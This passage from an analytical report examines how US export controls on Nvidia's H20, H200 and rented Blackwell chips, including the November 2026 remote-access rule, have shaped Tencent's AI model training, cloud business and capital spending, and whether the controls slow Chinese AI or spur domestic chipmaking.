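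Nvidia could not ship them because the US government had told it on 9 April that the H20 now needed a licence for China. The requirement covered chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government was thus again restricting chips by interconnect bandwidth, a measure it had dropped in 2023. TPP and density do not measure memory or interconnect performance, which were the H20's main strengths.

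In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had promised to grant licences for the H20, and the first ones followed in August. But China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

### The H200

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It has the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is also 15,832 and it needs a full licence under the 2023 test. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow its sale to approved customers in China. BIS implemented this through *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. The change took effect on 15 January 2026, alongside a US tariff on chips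 in the same performance range, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

The conditions in the Federal Register cap a chip's shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped for use in the US. An independent US laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Even so, BIS was now prepared to license a better chip than the H800, with the same arithmetic speed, more memory and links more than twice as fast.

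Few H200s reached the mainland. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent and ByteDance had each received about 10,000 in the preceding weeks, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. To support Chinese chipmakers, Beijing wanted the two companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland, and regulators said the companies could ship it to Hong Kong.

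The figures came from two unnamed people. A summary of the same report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, adds that Hong Kong has too few data centres and too little spare power to take many H200s. It also puts Nvidia's stock at about 500,000 H200s, mostly reserved for Chinese customers but held back by Beijing's restrictions. China's state planning commission had to approve each purchase.

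Ten thousand H200s have the same arithmetic speed as 10,000 H800s, a fifth of the number Omdia thought Tencent had bought in 2023. Those H200s may also have been the last for some time. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Nvidia said in November 2026 it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, and links the decision to the company's tougher stance on China after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive.

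### Chinese chips

Judging by their specifications, Huawei's Ascend chips were a better substitute for the H800 than the H20. The Ascend 910C, which Huawei began supplying in quantity in 2025, performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 80% of the H800's speed and more than five times the H20's. But Chinese factories could not make enough advanced chips, partly because separate US controls restrict their access to chipmaking equipment and high-speed memory. Engineers also had to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

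Tencent had a reason to adapt to Chinese chips even while it could buy H20s, since the US could block their sale at any time. In September 2025, Tencent said it had adapted its cloud to the main Chinese chips. It is also a large shareholder in Enflame, a Shanghai company that designs AI chips.

By November 2026 Tencent was relying on Chinese chips for part of its inference. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, told analysts that inference could now run on a "surprisingly limited number" of them, as Ganglani (2026) reported in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. Lau agreed that domestic supply should be able to cover inference, particularly for smaller, more efficient models. Neither said how many chips this took or named a supplier.

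Tencent's new models help explain why fewer chips might be enough. Hy4 flash, which it released in mid-November, has 224 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them at a time, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). In Tencent's own tests, a task cost a twentieth as much on Hy4 flash as on the full Hy4.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting was the only legal way for Tencent to use Nvidia's best chips. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

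In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had gained access to most of about 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, at a data centre in Osaka run by the Japanese company Datasection. If these were B200s, a common Blackwell model with a TPP of about 36,000, all 15,000 together would have had the arithmetic speed of some 34,000 H800s. Omdia estimated that Tencent bought 230,000 chips in 2024, which would have had about the same combined speed if they were all H20s. Tencent could therefore have gained nearly as much computing power for training from this one rental as from a year of purchases.

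BIS closed most of this route in November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. The official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows that they are for a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or whose ultimate parent is. The text does not prohibit renting itself, and BIS will review licence applications case by case.

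The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several linked ones that work as a whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That allows up to 757 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or about 333 B200s. The reported Osaka site is about 45 times the B200 limit, too large to escape the rule.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or it may "face future export restrictions". A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, even if its chips arrived legally for another purpose.

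BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees. Tencent could use this exemption for advertising and video recommendations, but not for training Hunyuan. The rule also appears not to cover data centres inside the US, because a chip that stays there is neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the US are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The licence requirement affects Tencent indirectly, by making it harder for other companies in those countries to build data centres that Tencent might rent from.

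The new rule also conflicted with Beijing's policy on the H200. Beijing wanted Tencent to keep most of its licensed chips outside the mainland, but Washington was now restricting the computing power that Chinese companies could use there.

### Lau's expectations and what happened

In November 2023 Lau expected Tencent's chips to last for at least a couple more generations of Hunyuan. In May 2025, after the US had restricted the H20, he again told investors that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train several more generations. In 2026 Tencent released a major version about every two months, by IT168's count, and it launched Hy4 on 4 November. Hy4 has the same number of parameters as its preview version but received much more training, so Tencent evidently had enough computing power for that model.

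His forecast was right, but the chips Tencent had in 2023 may not fully explain why. Tencent had since bought H20s and H200s and reportedly rented Blackwells, and it has not said which chips trained Hy4. The controls may also have slowed Tencent even though it kept releasing new models. In its results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公布* (2026), Tencent said Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on the Agent Arena leaderboard at its release. Other Chinese developers faced much the same restrictions, so the ranking can't show how much the controls held them all back.

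Lau had also expected the ban to hurt Tencent's chip rental business, and for two years the evidence supported this. In November 2025 he said a chip shortage was holding back cloud growth and Tencent was giving priority to its own needs. But cloud revenue growth accelerated to 35% in the third quarter of 2026, which Tencent attributed partly to allocating more computing power to chip rental and sales of access to AI models. Lau said chip rental revenue had grown by more than 30%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026).

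On the results call on 18 November 2026, Mitchell said Tencent expected the new US rule to have no impact on its cloud business, because that business mainly runs inference. The 35% growth was for a quarter that ended seven weeks before the rule took effect, so it can't show whether he was right.

Lau was less optimistic about training. He said on the same call that the next version of Hunyuan would now take longer to train and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He said all Chinese companies would have less advanced computing power, regardless of when they had begun leasing or building capacity abroad. This is Tencent's clearest admission that US controls were slowing its models. It is somewhat credible because company presidents usually prefer to reassure investors, as Lau had done in 2023. However, he did not say how long the delay would be, and a company may also find it convenient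 to blame a new rule for a late model.

### What limited Tencent's supply

The 2023 rule made each chip that Tencent could buy from Nvidia much less useful for training, but Tencent still bought large numbers of chips in 2024, according to Omdia's estimate. Tencent made its most specific complaints in November 2025, after the US and then Beijing had restricted the H20, and in November 2026, after the US had restricted remote access.

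Tencent's capital spending fits this timing, falling from an average of 23.3 billion yuan a quarter in the first half of 2025 to 13.0 billion in the third quarter. Lau attributed the low spending to chip availability. The figures include land, offices and data centres as well as computers, so they are only a rough guide to chip purchases.

A shortage of Nvidia chips cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Alibaba faced the same rules and spent far more. Ganglani reported that Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, which implies about 31.6 billion a year earlier, more than twice Tencent's figure. Supply may explain part of the difference, since Alibaba designs its own AI chips. But Alibaba also has a larger cloud business and had committed earlier to heavy spending on AI. Tencent had some choice over how much to invest and how to divide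 its chips between its own models and its cloud customers.

Tencent then changed course and raised its capital spending to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times the figure a year earlier and well above Alibaba's. It also prepaid about 86 billion yuan for computing power, by 智东西's calculation, which pushed its free cash flow to minus 69.1 billion yuan.

Tencent can have spent little of this on the H200s that reached the mainland. Even at an assumed $40,000 each, 10,000 would have cost about 2.7 billion yuan, or 3% of that quarter's capital spending. Tencent does not publish a breakdown, but the rest may have gone on Chinese chips, data centres and equipment abroad. The spending suggests that Tencent could by then find much more to buy than in 2025.

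Beijing's limits mattered most in the summer of 2026, when Chinese policy was the immediate obstacle to Tencent getting most of the H200s that the US had cleared it to buy. Beijing might have been less determined to restrict imports if the US had not shown since 2022 that it could cut off supply, so the effects of US and Chinese policy are hard to separate completely.

### Do the controls slow Chinese AI or speed up Chinese chipmaking?

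Supporters of the controls argue that leading Chinese models still depend on Nvidia, so restricting its chips delays them. Lau's statement about the next Hunyuan supports this, as does a warning from Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, that the November 2026 rule would affect the next year's products and services. He suggested that cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30% and 45%; Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue had just grown by 53%. According to ABC News, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If that estimate is about right, the new rule threatens a large part of the country's computing power.

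Critics reply that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop and buy domestic chips. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Lau predicted in November 2026 that the latest restrictions would "speed up" China's chip industry. Wu said Alibaba was progressing faster than it had expected with domestic computing power and that its current chips could already support training very large models.

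These speakers all have interests in the matter. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, and Alibaba plans to list its chip division on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Tencent's experience only partly supports the critics. The company appears to have found Chinese chips good enough for much of its inference. But three years after Lau began looking for a Chinese source of training chips, losing access to Nvidia's chips abroad still delayed Tencent's next model.

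DeepSeek's success is also weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears. Its V3 model, the basis for R1, performed well after training on only 2,048 H800s, which showed that a Chinese company could do a great deal with few chips. But DeepSeek could have bought those H800s legally before the US banned them in October 2023, so its success is little evidence of how well a company could train without them.

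The two positions are compatible if the delay comes first and the domestic chips come later. Lau expects this order. He said the US ban would slow AI down but that the Chinese supply chain would catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), which also reported that Tencent's heavy spending on computing power would continue until 2028. Wu expects Alibaba's chip production to increase substantially in 2027 or 2028. It is less clear how much of that growth the controls caused. Beijing was already keeping H200s out of the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers while Washington was willing to license the chips, so some of the demand for domestic chips would probably have remained even if the US had relaxed its rules further.
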